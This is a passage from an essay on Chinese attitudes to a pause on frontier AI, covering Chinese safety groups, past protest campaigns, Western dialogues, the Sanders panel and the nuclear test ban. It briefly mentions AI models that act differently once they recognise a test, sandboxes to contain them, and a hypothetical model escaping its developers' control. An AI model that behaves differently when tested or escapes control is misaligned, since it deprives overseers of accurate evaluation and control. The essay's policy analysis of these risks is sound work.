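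Other foreign organisations do translate their appeals. The Elders (2026), a group of former heads of state and other public figures, published a Chinese version of a declaration on AI in March. The declaration rejects the idea that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety and asks governments to regulate AI, but it does not mention a pause.

Lao Mein thought the obstacles were cultural as well as legal. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023) reported that Chinese forums on AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates and people outside China, writing in English. Asked whether Chinese people object to helping others, Lao Mein replied, "We hold volunteering in contempt." Lao Mein also said that colleagues found AI risk interesting and would consider working on it if the pay was good.

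This is one person's impression. A commenter who grew up in China knew many young people there who wanted to do good, and huge numbers of Chinese people volunteered after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. But Lao Mein may be right that an unpaid movement imported from abroad would put people off, and that a paid research job would attract more of them.

### Concordia AI and the Beijing institute

Paid research is roughly what the existing Chinese organisations offer. In 2023, Lao Mein considered Anyuan, better known abroad as Concordia AI, the only significant AI safety group in China, and said it worked only on building the field. Concordia AI now does much more. It calls itself a social enterprise and has offices in Beijing and Singapore. GovAI's profile of Concordia AI's founder, *Brian Tse*, lists him as an adviser to WAIC, a member of the safety committee of China's AI industry alliance,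 and an expert for a think tank under the national science association.

Concordia AI publishes research, tests models and brings people together. According to its *AI Safety in China* newsletter, its monitoring platform showed in early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia also hosted a forum at WAIC with Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan. Abroad, its staff handle relations with the UN, AI summits and Track 2 dialogues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

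Concordia does not appear to have taken a position on a pause, although its newsletter covered the September debate about pacing frontier AI development. Little public information is available about its funding. Its silence on a pause may reflect its staff's views, but it would be sensible even if they privately wanted one, because Concordia depends on access to officials and companies and could lose it by demanding that those companies stop. Its measurements may do more to support a pause than publicly calling for one would, since a conditional pause would need someone in China to determine when a model had become too dangerous.

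The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is closer to the state. Founded in 2024 and backed by the city government, it works on risk assessment, safety research and governance advice. It has no known position on a pause, though its head, Zeng Yi, has personally supported one.

Zeng's interview about superintelligence also shows how a Chinese expert can make an argument for going slower acceptable. In the English excerpts in China Daily, he placed the main responsibility on countries with advanced AI. In the Chinese original in People's Daily (2026), he singled out "developed countries" with advanced technology, just after his interviewer had said that some developed countries had their foot flat on the accelerator. China officially considers itself a developing country, so Chinese readers could take this as a demand mainly on the United States.

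The central government also pays for some safety work. In 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China offered 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each for six projects on generative AI, and two of its six suggested topics concerned safety. The grants are tiny by the field's standards, but applying for them is legal and respectable, unlike joining a pause campaign.

### When objections have worked

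Chinese opponents of technology have won their clearest victories against factories making paraxylene (PX), a chemical used in polyester. In March 2007 the chemist Zhao Yufen and 104 other CPPCC members proposed relocating a plant planned for the port city of Xiamen. Residents spread warnings by text message, and in June thousands of them walked through the city in a protest they called a "stroll". Officials, who had already suspended the project, then held public hearings and moved the plant down the coast, where it later had two explosions.

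More than 10,000 people protested against a paraxylene (PX) plant in Dalian in August 2011, and officials promised the same day to close and relocate it. Residents of Ningbo, Kunming and Maoming protested against similar projects over the next three years. The authorities usually made concessions but also detained some protesters. China's total PX production kept growing throughout, because the protests affected only where plants were built.

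Opposition to genetically modified (GM) food was national and lasted much longer. The agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two strains of GM rice in 2009, which brought China close to planting a GM staple. Greenpeace, left-wing nationalists and the television presenter Cui Yongyuan campaigned against it, and a major general asked in the press whether GM crops were a foreign plot. In 2012 people learned that an American-led study had fed GM rice to children in Hunan without telling their parents what it was, and three Chinese officials lost their jobs.

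The government didn't let farmers grow the rice commercially, though it never banned GM research and tried to persuade the public that the food was safe. It approved the first GM maize and soybean varieties for wider planting only in 2023, mainly to provide animal feed and reduce imports. So a broad campaign, with support inside the establishment, helped hold back a technology that the state had spent years developing.

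The robotaxi complaints in Wuhan achieved much less. By mid-2024 Baidu had several hundred driverless taxis in the city, charging much lower fares than ordinary cabs. A local taxi firm asked the transport authorities to limit them, saying they were taking its drivers' livelihoods. Residents complained on the city's message board that the cars hesitated and blocked traffic. After one hit a pedestrian in July, discussion of the robotaxis spread across Chinese social media. The authorities let the service continue, and Baidu expanded it.

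Scientists got the fastest response from the government. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth to make them resistant to HIV. Within about a day, 122 Chinese scientists published a joint statement on the social media site Weibo calling the experiment crazy and demanding tighter supervision. That week the science ministry ordered He to stop work. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 a change to the criminal law made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos.

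### Whether a pause resembles these cases

| Case | Harm people could point to | Conflict with national strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX plants | Pollution and accidents near homes | Little, since plants could move | Several plants moved or cancelled |
| GM food | Fears about everyone's food, and one scandal involving children | Some, but fear of foreign seed companies also counted | GM staples delayed for over a decade |
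| Robotaxis | Lost fares, blocked roads, one collision | Strong | Service expanded |
| Gene-edited babies | Identifiable children | None | Work stopped, scientist jailed |
| Pause on frontier AI | None yet from superintelligence | Strong | No campaign |

Having visible victims helped a campaign but did not guarantee success. Wuhan's taxi drivers were easy to identify and were losing money, but they were objecting to an industry in which Beijing wanted to lead. The harm did not have to be local, since the GM campaign succeeded with a fear that applied to everyone who ate rice. The results best fit the explanation that campaigns fail when they conflict with national strategy, but four famous cases can't prove this, and quieter objections may have failed without being recorded.

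The largest recent exception concerned Covid policy rather than a technology. In November 2022 people in many cities protested against China's lockdowns, a policy closely associated with Xi, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks. But the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, so officials had other reasons to lift them. Police later tracked down and detained some of the protesters.

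A campaign for a pause on frontier AI has almost none of these helpful features. Superintelligence does not exist, so it has no victims, and a risk to all of humanity gives no particular group a reason to complain to local officials. Local grievances can help American organisers, and some of the San Francisco protesters carried signs about the water that data centres use. A Chinese town might well stop a data centre on those grounds, but the developer could build it in another province, as with PX, and train the same model there.

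Nationalism helped the opponents of GM food, who could present it as an American product that threatened Chinese families. Nationalism currently works against a pause, because the best-known calls to slow down come from American companies that also want to restrict China's access to chips. A Chinese campaign would have to present uncontrolled AI as a foreign danger, and even then its supporters might conclude that China should build a better AI of its own.

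The He Jiankui case is the most promising model, because Chinese scientists got a dangerous line of research stopped without organising a movement. But He Jiankui was easy to abandon because he had acted largely in secret, broken existing ethical guidelines and embarrassed the country. DeepSeek and Alibaba, by contrast, are national champions doing what the government wants. A joint statement from scientists probably could not have the same effect without a comparable shock, such as a Chinese model escaping its developers' control and causing obvious damage.

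They could direct it to the ethics review system, which China tightened after the scandal. Rules in force since December 2023 require a second review by outside experts for some AI research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. Officials could extend this requirement to the largest training runs without a new law. The reviewers could then hold up an individual dangerous project, but they would have no power over American projects.

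## What Western efforts to persuade China have achieved

Western organisations have built lasting contacts with senior Chinese AI scientists. There is no sign that any of these organisations has persuaded the Chinese government to consider a pause, and most have never asked it to. The groups that want a pause aim most of their work at Western readers, partly to convince them that China might agree to one.

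### Who asks China for what

| Organisation | Whom it reaches in China | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Senior scientists, a few executives, and officials who come to meet them | Red lines and testing |
| Brookings Institution | Scholars and former officials, through Tsinghua CISS | Limits on military AI, shared terminology |
| Future of Life Institute | Scientists who sign its appeals | A pause (2023), a prohibition of superintelligence (2025) |
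| MIRI | Hardly anyone, judging by its public work | A prohibition by treaty |

The Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, has the steadiest programme. In March 2026 its chief executive, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to discuss safety research with Andrew Yao and his colleagues, according to Tsinghua University. The forum's contacts are few but very senior. Their most far-reaching joint step is the Venice proposal, which would let outside experts delay the training of a risky model.

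Brookings, a Washington think tank, has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua CISS since 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the American side. They discussed, among other things, which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. In 2023 a mediation group convened private talks in Geneva between Chinese experts and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

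Track 2 dialogues mostly work by repetition. Roughly the same people meet in private every few months, agree not to quote each other, and then brief their own governments. This lets officials try out an idea without committing to it. The results are hard to assess, because a government that adopts an idea rarely credits the dialogue where its advisers heard it.

Only China's leadership can act on the proposals that Chinese participants bring home. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told an audience in October 2026 that official dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

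The Future of Life Institute is the only organisation in the table that has clearly got Chinese people to back a halt, by collecting their signatures, but it does most of its polling and lobbying in the West. MIRI wrote its memo on Chinese statements for Western readers who assume Beijing would never cooperate, and there is no sign of a MIRI campaign in Chinese.

The groups with the best access to Chinese experts ask for the least. This may be partly because many people who run dialogues don't want a pause. Asking for less is also prudent, because a Chinese university can host a seminar on testing much more easily than one on shutting down DeepSeek's next training run.

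### The Sanders panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, two weeks before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion at the US Capitol on AI's existential risks. Max Tegmark and David Krueger spoke alongside two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined online. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and Sanders's team streamed it live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). None of the published accounts identifies who approached the Chinese guests.

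Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the full transcript, which shows that Zeng directly and publicly endorsed the superintelligence statement. When Sanders asked whether warnings of extinction were exaggerated, Zeng brought up the statement, spoke of it as something he shared with Tegmark and Xue, and summed up its message as "we should stop superintelligence". His answer also suggests that Xue supports the statement. Xue did not correct him, but he didn't mention the statement himself either.

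Zeng's reasons differ from those of most Western campaigners. He thinks today's AI could already cause a catastrophe, because people credit it with an understanding it lacks and then trust it with decisions. His institute has sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human equivalent for every one. "AI is a mirror", he said, meaning that systems trained on human data pick up human vices. He also argued that nobody may ever be able to prove an AI completely safe, citing results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. At most, people could "maximize the level of safety" before moving on.

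Zeng then disagreed with Krueger about where this leads. Krueger had compared humanity's prospects under superintelligence to those of species that humans have driven extinct. Zeng replied that people could learn to treat other animals better, and could teach AI to be "super altruistic" towards humans as the weaker species. He hoped that humans, AI and other living things would share a society. "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," he added. He objected to how developers design it now.

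Zeng therefore wants superintelligence stopped until somebody can build an altruistic one. This fits the 2025 statement, which would lift the prohibition once its conditions were met, but it fits Sanders's own position less well. In September Sanders announced a bill that would immediately pause advanced AI, permanently ban superintelligence, and direct the government to work with other countries to prevent it worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A permanent ban would probably rule out Zeng's altruistic version too.

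Xue was more cautious. He said that international efforts to govern AI had been "not enough and not very effective", and blamed slow governments, rivalry between the major powers and uncertainty about the risks. He described Chinese regulation as quick and adaptable, and said that officials worked with companies and avoided heavy punishment unless there was a clear danger to the public. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China. He proposed "safe zones" where scientists from the two countries could develop safety standards and technology together, but did not call for any halt.

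Sanders did not ask either guest whether China would accept a pause. He asked them how AI might escape human control, how China regulates it, whether Chinese parents worry about screen time, and what we can learn from history about cooperating in a crisis. An answer about a pause would not have bound Beijing, but Sanders was talking to the chair of China's national AI governance committee, and Americans who oppose a pause raise that question more often than any other.

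Krueger said that "what about China?" was the objection he heard most often when he argued for slowing AI development, and that the US government had plainly never gone to Beijing and offered to stop. "We haven't even started trying", he said. There is no public record of such an offer, though the government may have made one privately.

Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, published its own report of the evening, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). It includes the warnings about uncontrollable AI and adds that the "safe zones" would include mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk. It leaves out Zeng's remark about stopping superintelligence.

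### What contact costs

Much of the criticism came before anyone had spoken. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, accused Sanders of handing China "a seat at the table", Fox News reported. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a "threat to national security", according to the left-wing blog Crooks and Liars (2026).

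The *Washington Post*'s editorial board then published "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", which said the two Chinese academics had made the case for using the UN to create guardrails. The transcript only loosely supports this description. Xue lists UN bodies among efforts he calls "fragmented", and neither he nor Zeng proposes a new role for the UN.

One reasonable objection is that Xue and Zeng both advise the Chinese government, so an American watching the stream had no way to tell their private opinions from the official line. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but did not want Americans to work through them with the Chinese Communist Party. But the two men's government ties are also much of the reason to invite them. Nobody in Beijing would have to listen to a Chinese critic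 with no official standing, even though that critic could speak more freely.

Sanders likes to cite the arms control agreements of the Cold War. In *Bernie the Dupe*, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion newsletter, Butler replied that the Soviets often broke them and that "only credible American force ensured compliance". He could have cited the Biological Weapons Convention, which Moscow signed in 1972 and then violated for years with a huge secret programme. But the convention had no inspections, so this is an argument for inspections more than against talking.

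Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). His case grew stronger on 14 May, when Bessent himself announced that American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Washington's official position seems to be that talks with China about AI are acceptable when the administration conducts them.

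The suspicion spread to campaigns with a weaker connection to China. Domino Theory describes a report by Sam Lyman, Bessent's former chief speechwriter, which claimed that China-linked groups were amplifying American opposition to data centres. In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a similar allegation (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* alleged that Beijing appeared to be working through Sanders himself.

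Domino Theory found little independent investigation in Lyman's report. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology policy, thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting arguments that Americans were already having. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who is not sympathetic to Beijing, doubted that telling millions of Americans that the Communist Party had paid for their opinions would persuade anyone.

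It is hard to say how much damage the panel did, because no poll seems to have measured it and Sanders already had many critics over his March bill to halt the building of data centres. He continued his campaign and went on to propose the ban. He announced Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers for a private Senate briefing in September, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. None of the three works in China. That may be a coincidence, but Sanders was trying to attract Republicans and had a good reason to leave out speakers from China.

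Groups that court conservatives frame the subject differently. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants Washington to talk to Beijing "from a position of strength" and calls the Communist Party an adversary, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*. This framing is probably better received in Congress than it would be at Tsinghua.

Foreign backing can also hurt an idea in China, though the evidence for this is thinner. The clearest case is Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Beijing dismissed as a Cold War script, probably in part because of the chip controls attached to it. Even so, a Chinese scientist who repeated his proposal the next week would have had to explain why it wasn't an American plan. Xue's institute publicised an American invitation, but its report contained nothing Beijing would object to.

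Chinese supporters who take money or slogans from abroad look like foreign agents, and American campaigners look like dupes for having Chinese support. Scientific meetings raise these suspicions least, which may be why they have lasted.

### What the outreach has produced

Outreach has been most successful at building contacts. IDAIS has continued through a change of American president and several trade disputes. Xue and Zeng agreed to appear before an American audience when doing so carried some risk for everyone involved. But the same few people keep taking part, and the network would be much weaker if Yao retired and Xue lost his committee.

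Sharing knowledge of the risks has probably worked too, but its effect is hard to separate from what Chinese researchers learned by reading papers. A small group of them worried about AI before any of these dialogues began. Chinese researchers also have findings of their own to offer, such as Zeng's 94 classes of threat. At the Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that technical exchanges could now cover harder problems, such as how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test, or how to build a sandbox (a closed test environment) that contains it. He said neither side would have to promise restraint in return.

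The evidence that Western efforts have influenced official agendas is mixed. Tegmark's remarks in Beijing in 2024 may have helped the idea that became CnAISDA, but its founders wanted a Chinese institute before he spoke. Years of unofficial discussion of AI in nuclear command preceded the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and may have made it easier to draft, but the United States had already adopted the same policy on its own.

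The Sanders panel cannot be credited with the AI talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May. Sanders said during the discussion that a newspaper had reported the week before that AI safety would be on their agenda. On 11 May he tried to widen that agenda by asking both leaders for AI red lines and progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. The two leaders agreed to a dialogue and, in September, an incident channel.

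Western outreach has produced signatures in support of a pause from a few eminent Chinese scientists, but no support from the Chinese government. The method may not work, or three years may be too short to judge it.

### The nuclear test ban

In 1963 China denounced a partial ban on nuclear tests as a fraud. On 24 September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and domestic influences on China's arms control and nonproliferation policies*, count this treaty among three arms control treaties that China signed in the 1990s after attacking them for years. China's present lack of interest in a pause is therefore poor evidence that it will never accept one.

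The test ban is the most useful comparison of the three. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) considers the ban's effect on China's own nuclear capabilities, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly limits who else may have the bomb. The ban also made new weapons harder to develop but left existing ones alone, much as a pause would leave existing AI models in use.

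American scientists had been talking to Chinese weapons scientists since the late 1980s. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, led a US National Academy of Sciences committee that met them regularly. These meetings were among China's first steps into international arms control. They helped create a group of Chinese specialists who understood how inspectors could verify a treaty and could explain it to their leaders. China's signature came less than a decade after the first meetings.

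That sounds encouraging for IDAIS, but the best-known research on the subject gives scientists only part of the credit. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States*, studied Chinese diplomats in four international security settings between 1980 and 2000, including the test-ban negotiations. He found that they accepted commitments that restricted China more as they spent more time among foreign counterparts, and he described three ways in which this happened:

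- mimicking, when newcomers copy what everyone else does because they don't yet know how to behave
- social influence, when a government changes its conduct to win status or avoid shame, without changing its mind
- persuasion, when people come to believe something new

Johnston mainly credits social influence for China's agreement to the test ban. China wanted to look like a responsible major power and did not want to be the country that wrecked the treaty. On this account, Chinese leaders had to find refusing embarrassing, but they did not have to be convinced that testing was wrong. They felt that embarrassment through years of official negotiation, which Track 2 meetings can prepare for but can't replace.

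China had other reasons to sign the test ban. The developing countries whose support it courted wanted a ban. Japan suspended most of its grant aid to China in 1995 in protest at Chinese tests, and the United States used incentives and threats to influence Chinese arms policy throughout the 1990s. China had also finished the tests it wanted, carrying out the last one on 29 July 1996, less than two months before it signed.

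AI differs from nuclear testing in ways that mostly make a pause harder:

- Seismometers can pick up an underground explosion from thousands of miles away, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.
- Nuclear tests earned nobody any money, whereas frontier AI companies expect to earn a great deal from their next models.
- China already had a working deterrent in 1996 and could stop testing without losing it. A country that stops developing AI while it is behind has no such assurance.
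- The diplomacy took years. Chinese models have gone from 15% behind American ones to about 3% behind within 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily.

Persuading China should be easier than it was with the bomb, provided its leaders believe in the danger. An AI that nobody could control would threaten them directly, while a nuclear test threatened mainly China's rivals and the people living downwind. But James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the two governments see the risk alike. Asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he said the short answer was no and suggested starting with standards and guidelines.

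The test ban is also only a partial success. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has never ratified it, and it has not come into force. Only a voluntary moratorium is in place, and Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* describes renewed debate in Washington and Moscow about testing again.

### Whether the United States should stop first

Some supporters of a pause think Beijing would take more notice of American restraint than of any amount of advocacy. The argument has force because Chinese officials have heard American executives call for a slowdown while their own companies build larger models and lobby for chip controls. A country that halted its own training runs would be giving up something valuable, which would be harder to dismiss as a Cold War script. Johnston's findings also support the argument, since it is hard to shame a government for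 something you are still doing.

The history of nuclear testing partly supports this. The United States carried out its last test in September 1992 and began a moratorium the next month. Russia had already stopped. China then carried out seven more tests before it stopped as well, and each one drew more protest than it would have while the Americans were still testing.

China took almost four years to stop nuclear testing, however. The United States could wait because it had carried out more than 1,000 tests to China's 38, and seven more Chinese tests did not threaten its lead. The American lead in AI is between three and nine months. Even if Chinese labs slowed down without American models to learn from, four years would be more than enough for them to catch up and move ahead. By then Beijing would have less reason to stop, and Washington would be under heavy pressure to resume development.

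Critics of American restraint expect even less. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that an American slowdown "would not be reciprocated", and that powerful countries set international rules, so a country that falls behind loses its say in them. Mittal, in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, thinks a pause would hurt American AI and benefit China. Bessent has made the most specific case. Lawder reported that he told CNBC in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails only because of the American lead.

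Bessent's theory that a big American lead makes China willing to talk doesn't fit the last few years very well. Chinese officials dismissed talk of runaway AI in Geneva, when the lead was larger. Xi raised human control himself in Shenzhen, after it had shrunk. Much else changed in between, including the models, so this doesn't prove that a smaller lead makes China keener to talk, but it does suggest that a big lead isn't the reason China talks.

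Washington could also take a smaller step than stopping alone, one that China could match. The Diplomat (2021) proposed this for nuclear weapons, with the two countries ratifying the test ban at about the same time so that neither had to trust the other for long. Neither has ratified it. In AI, each government might publish the same safety tests for its leading models, or delay a release on the same grounds.

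The president could also announce that the United States would halt AI training above a stated level if China did the same and both let inspectors check. Krueger says nobody has made this offer. The United States would give up almost nothing unless China accepted, and no American lab would have to stop first. Beijing might suspect a trap, especially if the chip controls stayed in place. But it would have to answer a government instead of a reporter, and a refusal would at least give Bessent some evidence for his claim that "the Chinese won't pause".
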